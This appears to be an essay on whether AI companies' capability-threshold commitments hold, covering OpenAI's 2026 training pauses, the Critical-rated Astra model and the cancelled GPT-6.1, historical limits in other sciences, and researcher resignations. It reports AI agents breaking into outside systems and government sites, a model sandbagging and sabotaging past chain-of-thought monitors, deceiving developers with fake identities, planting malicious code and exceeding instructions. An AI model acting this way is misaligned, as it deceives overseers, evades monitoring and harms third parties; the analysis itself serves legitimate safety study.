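In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High level for biology. The company responded by strengthening safeguards, testing more, getting help from outside experts and adding security controls. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyber capability, and it strengthened its protections with each later launch. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity.

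These cases resemble that of Opus 4. The threshold determined which safeguards a model needed before release, and the company released the model once they were in place. Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep training stronger models, and the trouble started in its own research systems.

### A training pause that no threshold triggered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

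The agents were not running on Astra, which later became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so they must have been running on models without that rating. A developer that waited for a Critical rating before tightening control of its training would have acted too late to prevent this attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume.

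OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August the company was still doing smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence that its models were well aligned. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. If the hold on the large run began in July with the other pauses, it lasted at least four weeks. By the time it ended, Astra's test results had given OpenAI another reason for caution.

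### The first Critical rating

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model is Critical under OpenAI's definition if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
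- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI applied its promised development halt job by job. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue, so development never stopped completely. On 18 August a "significant number" of jobs were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. This is a sensible way to halt, since people need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it.

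Over the next few weeks, OpenAI found clear evidence that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of the system.

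A capability threshold is easier to apply to hacking than to biology, because researchers can safely let a model attack a real browser in isolation and then report the flaws to the browser's makers. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating in 25 days. Anthropic never got as clear an answer about bioweapons.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, but its *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed".

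### How good Astra's safeguards were

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to recreate the incentive behind the Hugging Face attack. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did.

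At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, an attacker who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and bans. But a determined attacker will try more than once, so the single-attempt figure overstates the protection that refusals provide.

Astra also had more control than its predecessor over its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before acting and that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this mostly under instruction and broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

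That finding matters for thresholds generally because it shows that a model can now hide an ability, at least on request. A developer relying on a low test score therefore needs some reason to think the model performed as well as it could.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and planted malicious code in open-source projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

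OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so both sets of results can be correct. Astra may follow an explicit restriction and still behave badly where nobody has stated one. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient before this evidence was public.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 25 September, four weeks after restarting its large run, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. In one case, they found developer keys for access to Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The incidents show that the company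 did not yet know everything that had gone wrong, but because they dated from the summer, they do not show that the safeguards it added in August had failed.

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, Jackson reports. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to get a task done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That improvement would have made both faults more dangerous.

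OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Hubinger describes as having failed a safety evaluation. This is the only case here in which a developer cancelled a release outright. OpenAI changed its plans because of evidence about how its models behaved, not because a model reached one of the written thresholds, which measured what models could do.

News reports called the decision a delay, a shelving or a cancellation. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 but kept its base model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the decision. That may have been long enough to correct the faults with more alignment training, but it was also long enough to produce a model that does better on the tests without being much safer, which is the problem Habryka foresaw in 2023.

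The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour. After release, it guards against misuse and misaligned actions.

The research stage had changed most since the summer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection, and a job would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had got online. Staff could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to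 the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Promised response | Actual response | Delay | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Bioweapons threshold not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards | None announced | Release |
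| OpenAI models at or near High, 2025 to 2026 | Biological or cyber capability | No release until risks were sufficiently low | Stronger safeguards | Not stated | Training and releases |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Incident | No threshold involved | Some training paused | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber capability not ruled out, then confirmed | Development halted until safeguards were adequate | Work below the new security standard paused | Release 27 days after the warning | Work that met the standard |
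| US government websites, September 2026 | Incidents | No threshold involved | Training of the latest models paused | No end date given | Sale of existing models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor alignment results | No threshold involved | Release cancelled | GPT-6.2 released 50 days later | Work on the same base model |

### Safeguards in time, or a gate that always opens

A defender of if-then commitments can say that the thresholds worked. The promise was to have safeguards in place before going further, not to stop for good, and in both threshold cases with a clear record, Opus 4 and Astra, the developer added them before release. Astra's rating also placed a real burden on OpenAI, which said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored.

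A critic could say of the same events that the threshold stops the company only until it declares its own safeguards adequate. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed. Its framework requires it to minimise risk "sufficiently" but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI also had strong reasons to pass Astra. Jackson notes that the company dropped GPT-6.1 just before its annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

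A run of releases is weak evidence for either view. Suppose an honest developer has adequate safeguards ready for 80 percent of its models (an invented figure), while a careless one approves every model. The honest developer would still release four models in a row 41 percent of the time. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence, because a company that approved every model would have released it.

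I think OpenAI does sometimes keep the gate shut, but it still decides when to open it. These cases are a reason to raise *w*, the chance that a developer stops when it detects danger, for halts of a few weeks with an end in sight. They help little in estimating *w* for a year-long halt, or for a danger that no known safeguard can contain, because no developer has yet faced either situation at a threshold.

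OpenAI's response to its "Critical" threshold should worry anyone who keeps working at an AI company because they expect it to stop at the dangerous level. "Critical" was OpenAI's highest level, and the first model to reach it was on sale within a month. Sam Altman had presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise. "We always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, he wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI did act, but an employee who expected a lasting stop would have been mistaken.

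OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the end of GPT-6.1, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would move the burden of proof towards the developer, as Campos wanted in 2023. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

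Who judges the documents would matter as much as what they contain. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide, and wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they can be released. A government could also stop a competitor from releasing a model with the same faults, which OpenAI cannot do by holding back its own.

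## Conditional and outright limits in other sciences

AI companies' promises to stop at a threshold are little more than three years old, too recent to show how they affect people's attitudes. Limits in other sciences have lasted longer. Some took the form "not yet" or "not beyond this point", while others ruled out an act altogether.

### How disapproval spreads

Political scientists call a shared standard of proper behaviour a *norm*. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) explain in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that we can recognise a norm by the disapproval or stigma people face for breaking it. Once a norm is completely settled, people who follow it get no reaction because nobody considers doing otherwise, which makes the norm close to a taboo.

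Their account has three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. After a tipping point, other governments copy them under pressure to conform. Finally, people take the norm for granted. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach that point, when 20 states had adopted it. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Some campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with less success.

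Finnemore and Sikkink collect several guesses about which norms succeed. Clear and specific norms should do better than complicated ones. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people should also do well, especially when few steps separate the cause from the injury. Capability thresholds look weak on both counts, because Anthropic needs several paragraphs to define automated AI research and many steps separate any one training run from anybody's death.

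In this theory, a conditional norm can still carry a stigma. Finnemore and Sikkink quote the political scientist James Fearon, who gives the general form of a social norm as "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". But the condition determines who is blamed. If the norm is "don't train past the threshold without safeguards", people will disapprove of a developer who does that, and have no reason to disapprove of one who works right up to the threshold. Such a norm does not help make the work itself disreputable, and may make that harder, because people below the threshold can point out that they are following the rules.

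Excuses are evidence of a norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Anthropic's long explanation of why it dropped its pause commitment suggests that some norm about keeping such promises exists in AI, but xAI's silence when it removed its thresholds suggests the norm is weak.

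### Why simple lines are easier to hold

The economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career studying where people who distrust each other can stop. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes his argument about poison gas. "No gas" is simple, but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Two enemies who cannot negotiate are unlikely to settle on the same answer, because there are many possible ones, such as gas only on soldiers or gas only in defence.

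Schelling applied this to nuclear weapons in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear bombs smaller than the largest conventional ones, so the size of the explosion was no longer a reason to treat them differently. People who wanted to keep the distinction replied that once an army used any nuclear weapon, there would be no natural place to stop. Some compared using one to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. They called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a "firebreak". They objected to the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, because commanders might be tempted to use it.

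Quinn's self-torturer has the same trouble stopping at setting 300, but having the device on differs in kind from having it off. A line at zero is easier to defend than a line at 300 because nobody can call crossing it a continuation of what he was already doing.

Such a line also forbids harmless things. In the 1970s engineers proposed making electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they wanted people to keep regarding even "good" nuclear explosions as bad. People who take this attitude to AI would have to give up some useful and fairly safe systems.

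Schelling thought such lines could be destroyed. He warned that someone who dislikes a taboo can weaken it on minor occasions so that it won't constrain them on an important one. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, tried to do this in the 1950s.

### Poison gas

At the Hague in 1899, before gas weapons existed, governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, think the governments agreed largely because they didn't expect the ban to matter. The agreement was conditional on other countries' behaviour. It applied only in wars between signatories, and lapsed if a non-signatory joined the fighting.

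It failed its first test in the First World War, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which were not shells, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon. The experts thought the only workable limit was to forbid its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban instead. He met no strong opposition, though he would have settled for the experts' version if he had. The other delegates thought the ban only repeated older ones and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of gas in war.

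In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas even against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have worked very well and Japan could not have threatened to retaliate with gas. Historians usually attribute armies' restraint in that war to fear of retaliation, public abhorrence and lack of preparation. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because the ban had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

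Other governments broke the ban. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then pleaded self-defence while saying that it supported the general rule. Unlike Germany, it did not claim that gas was an acceptable weapon. The stigma had not stopped Iraq from using gas, but it had become strong enough to change how a government was willing to defend doing so.

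The stronger ban grew out of a heavily conditional one, which counts against the idea that a conditional limit always hinders a stigma. The 1899 agreement helped because later diplomats could claim to be repeating an existing rule while dropping most of its exceptions. Anthropic's revisions have instead expanded the exceptions for rivals from one version to the next.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no stigma. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan, according to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005). The US Air Force planned to use the bomb on enemy cities again.

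Tannenwald describes how people set the bomb apart from other weapons. President Truman kept it under civilian control and let only the president decide to use it. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category. In 1950 a petition to ban the bomb quickly gathered 500 million signatures, with help from the Soviet Union, which wanted to discredit a weapon that its rival had in greater numbers. Governments without nuclear weapons kept pressing for a ban.

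The United States resisted, and the Eisenhower administration promoted a competing norm under which nuclear weapons were acceptable for suitable military purposes. Dulles told colleagues in 1953 that they had to "remove the taboo", and in 1955 Eisenhower saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet". This conditional limit lost to the outright one. By 1964 President Johnson was telling the public that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and he mentioned the "19 peril-filled years" in which nobody had used one. Schelling thought those years had become an investment that countries did not want to throw away.

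The tradition of not using nuclear weapons might easily have broken down. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) records that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that during the 1961 Berlin crisis advisers gave President Kennedy a plan whose last phase included general nuclear war. Schelling admitted that nobody knows whether the tradition could have recovered if a president had broken it in Korea or Vietnam. Fear of retaliation also explains much of the restraint, especially from the 1960s on.

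The taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons doesn't cover making them or preparing to use them. A physicist could spend a career designing warheads without breaking it. That makes it a poor model for people who want to discourage AI development. The closest equivalent would be a taboo against *using* a dangerous AI system, but much of the danger may come from training the system and running it inside the company that built it.

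### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment with a virus that causes tumours in animals after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory staff. Others carried on. Time's *Doomsday* reports that about two years later Berg was shocked to learn that scientists were asking for materials to do the kind of experiment he had given up.

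In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or creating new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses

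The pause was to last until the potential hazards had been "better evaluated" or until "adequate methods" existed to prevent the spread of such molecules. The eleven signers admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done some of the pioneering experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

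The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed four levels of containment, from minimal to high risk, much like Anthropic's later AI Safety Levels. At the highest level, staff would work behind air locks and shower before leaving. Some experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

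The word "or" in the original condition made the restart possible. The scientists still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and wrote that judging the hazards had proved "extremely difficult". But they had realised they could breed bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) included such bacteria in its guidelines in July 1976. For one grade of weakened *E. coli*, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive in the environment.

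Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the rules were written so that the NIH could amend them. The research acquired no lasting stigma and has caused no known disaster. This seems like a good outcome, since a stigma would have held back a great deal of medicine without preventing harm.

This is a very strong precedent for supporters of if-then commitments. Scientists stopped before there was proof of danger, built safeguards and continued. But this was easy partly because the pause was short and the safeguards were affordable. The NIH also paid for most of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, whereas no funder has that power over the whole AI industry. Above all, the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. The scientists, who wanted to get back to work, decided to resume before they knew this, and the same decision could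 have ended badly.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive for research for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. According to the fertility regulator, the HFEA, research must stop at 14 days or when the *primitive streak* appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the start of the body's head-to-tail axis. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

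Warnock wanted a number that inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". She accepted that the exact figure was partly arbitrary but said the committee had not chosen it at random.

The 14-day limit restricted researchers very little at first because they could not keep embryos alive that long, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research*. That changed in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments because of the limit. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. Its new guidelines allowed such research if national law permitted it, the public broadly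 supported it and a specialist review approved it.

British law still limits human embryo research to 14 days. In 2024 the HFEA advised the government to extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. It would allow this case by case where there was a scientific justification, according to Gènéthique's *Royaume-Uni : le Nuffield Council on Bioethics favorable à la recherche sur l’embryon* (2026).

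Moving the 14-day limit could reflect either learning or postponement. Peter Thompson, the chief executive of the HFEA, said that researchers can increasingly sustain embryos beyond 14 days. That cannot be a sufficient reason to move the limit, because a limit on growing embryos only matters once somebody can grow them that long. The better reason is what scientists might learn. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in a June 2026 briefing that little is known about development after day 14, and that research might help to explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. Warnock's committee could have guessed this in 1984, but it could not have known how useful research on the following two weeks of development would look today, or how the public would feel about it.

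This is also the clearest case of a conditional limit replacing a prohibition. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority for Enoch Powell's bill to ban research on human embryos, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later Parliament permitted the research up to 14 days. People who thought it was wrong at any stage did not get the ban they wanted, and scientists who followed the rule could say that Parliament had approved their work. Whether this was good depends on one's view of embryos, but it is fairly strong evidence that setting a limit can make the work before that limit respectable.

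### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo that will become a child changes every later generation too. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington wrote that it would be irresponsible to do this "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate.

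In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and when there was no reasonable alternative. The committee wanted continuing public discussion but no longer required broad agreement first.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which doctors can prevent in other ways, so he had not met the conditions of either statement. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Rice University investigated an American scientist who had worked with him, and Stanford investigated and cleared three of its staff who had known of He's plans.

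Scientists condemned He Jiankui so strongly that it would be hard to argue that conditional limits prevent stigma. But most of the criticism was that he had acted too early, in secret, and without proper consent or medical need. The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, called his claim "deeply disturbing", but they did not rule out the technique and said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials.

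People have disagreed about that ever since. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists writing in *Nature* called for a global moratorium on heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. A third summit, in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable "at this time". In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium. But that same year new companies, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, began to pursue the technique openly. Preventive, which announced $30 million in funding, said its purpose was to find out whether the technique could be used safely before trying it.

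That is how people justify deferral, and the 2015 wording makes the argument easy to use. Someone who takes "unless and until" seriously can treat the missing safety research as work to be done. One man went to prison for going ahead too soon, but investors still back people who say they will wait.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A *mirror bacterium* would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria populations.

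In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the *Science* article "Confronting risks of mirror life" that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating such bacteria. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

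This limit is also conditional, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Campos wanted. It also came early, when the authors thought building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so few people had careers, products or investors that depended on it. In 2025 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, a United Nations agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

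Researchers agree less about the steps leading to a mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting medicines, and the article did not propose stopping that work. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would be useful for making them but would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror cell. Some researchers want to stop short of building one, while others think a limit that early would give up useful chemistry to avoid a distant danger. So even in this field, people who agree never to make a mirror cell have to decide how close to get.

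### What separates the limits that held from those that moved

| Limit | What it forbids | Could anyone cross it when people set it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Use in war | No in 1899, yes by 1925 | Several breaches, but a stronger stigma over time |
| Nuclear weapons | First use in war | Yes | No use since 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, for now | Yes | Replaced after about seven months |
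| Human embryos, 1984 | Growth beyond 14 days | No | Still British law, relaxed in international guidelines |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Clinical use until it is safe and widely accepted | Yes, but not safely | Breach in 2018, companies pursuing it from 2025 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Creating a mirror organism | No | Too early to tell |

Clarity helps, but it was not enough to protect the 14-day limit on research. That limit is as clear as any in the table, and two British bodies have now proposed moving it. This may be because day 15 is so much like day 14. An argument for permitting two weeks of research will usually justify a little more, and the new proposals simply choose another number. The limit for gas and nuclear weapons is none at all, so there is no number to raise slightly.

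Keeping to a limit also strengthens it more when doing so requires a sacrifice. The 19 years without nuclear use that Schelling describes impressed Johnson because presidents had wanted to use the weapons and had not. From 1990 to 2016, nobody could easily have broken the 14-day limit on embryo research, so those 26 years did little to strengthen the rule for the time when scientists could break it. Anthropic's promise to pause was similar, since the company never had to keep it and dropped it when the sacrifice seemed near.

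The limits also differed in who maintained them. Ordinary protesters and countries without nuclear weapons did much to create the nuclear taboo, against the wishes of the US government. They had nothing to gain from an exception. At Asilomar, by contrast, most of those deciding were biologists who wanted to do the experiments. An AI company that writes, interprets and amends its own thresholds is much more like the biologists. But the pattern is not perfect, because the bodies that want to extend the embryo limit are a regulator and an ethics council.

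A limit may have been a good one even if it later moved. The DNA moratorium gave scientists time to think, and the danger was small. If it had become a taboo in 1974, it might have lasted for decades, because taboos discourage the experiments that could show they are mistaken. People who favour refusal in AI would have to accept this risk, but they can answer that it is worth taking when the possible harm is human extinction, which was never the main worry about *E. coli*.

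The cases differ on whether saying "not yet" stops a stigma from forming. The embryo limit made research on younger embryos respectable. The conditional rule on genome editing produced a fierce stigma against the man who broke it, but a much weaker one against his goal. A conditional agreement on gas became the basis for a broader ban. People seem to disapprove of what the rule forbids, and to extend that disapproval to the rest of the work only if somebody campaigns for it. A promise to stop at a capability threshold would then create little stigma against people working below it.

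These cases are weak evidence for any general rule. All of them are famous, and a forgotten limit would not be on the list. Each also has several possible explanations, such as fear of retaliation in the nuclear case and NIH funding in the DNA case. With so few cases, it is also easy to find patterns that arise by chance. Suppose someone sorts the five limits other than mirror life into those that held and those that moved, then looks for a feature that explains the difference. An irrelevant feature that is as likely to be present as absent would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

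## Refusal and stigma among AI researchers

A company's promise to stop at a later threshold gives its researchers an answer for friends who ask how they can work there. A researcher can agree with every frightening thing a critic says about future systems, then add that today's models are fairly safe and that the company has named the point at which it will stop. They then argue about dates and test results. The critic may still disapprove, but stigma requires a wrongful act, and on this account the researcher has not yet committed one. The promise can ease the researcher's conscience in the same way, by replacing "Should I be doing this?" with "Have we reached the threshold?", a question that a different team answers.

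A published threshold could also have the opposite effect, by giving staff and outsiders a fixed point at which to object. Employees can object to a broken promise by pointing to its text, without condemning their colleagues and several years of their own work, as they would if they condemned the whole enterprise. People can also use a threshold to decide when to act together. Suppose that 100 employees would each resign if at least 30 others did so at the same time (the numbers are invented). They could all wait for years, because none of them knows when the others will resign. If the company announces that it has crossed a threshold and is carrying on, all 100 have the same reason to leave at the same time. To coordinate, though, they need to hear the news at about the same time and feel free to discuss it.

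Danger thresholds may both help people object and lead them to put off refusing, but the two effects predict different behaviour. If the first is stronger, resignations and protests should cluster around crossed thresholds and broken pledges. If the second is stronger, frightened people should stay, and the few who leave should be those who no longer believe the promise to stop later.

### Why Jacob Coxon left

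Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He thought neither of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

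He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, but he worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to CTV News, he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

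Mills attributes his breaking point to both the pressure to win and models becoming harder to monitor. He said models that can detect when they are being tested were now "just a daily fact" of the work. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, gives recursive self-improvement as Mills's main concern. These are objections to the whole course of AI development.

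The dates support that reading. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left. He joined after the company dropped its pause commitment in February, so the broken promise cannot have driven him out. He also left two months before Anthropic declared that its automated AI research threshold had been met. METR later found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. If so, Coxon worked there for his last weeks after the threshold had been crossed but before anyone had declared it, and he had to rely on his own judgement, not the published threshold, to decide when to leave.

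Leaving cost him money, because Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their shares vest and he left after four. He still held shares in OpenAI. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

Coxon asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions now. Coxon was trying to give them a choice they would have to answer for now. By contrast, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who had resigned from Anthropic earlier, wrote when he left that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", Gizmodo reports. A colleague could agree with that without knowing what to stop doing.

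### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon had accused his colleagues of taking part in a gamble with everyone's lives. The two Anthropic employees whose replies drew the most attention, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, largely agreed with him about the danger and kept their jobs. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, being worried does not reliably lead people to leave Anthropic, since the most worried employees are also the most senior.

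In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Hubinger accepted Coxon's accusation but argued for deferring a stop because present models carry little risk. When colleagues accept such an accusation and keep working, the accuser has little more to say. This is roughly what we would expect if deferral protects the work from disapproval.

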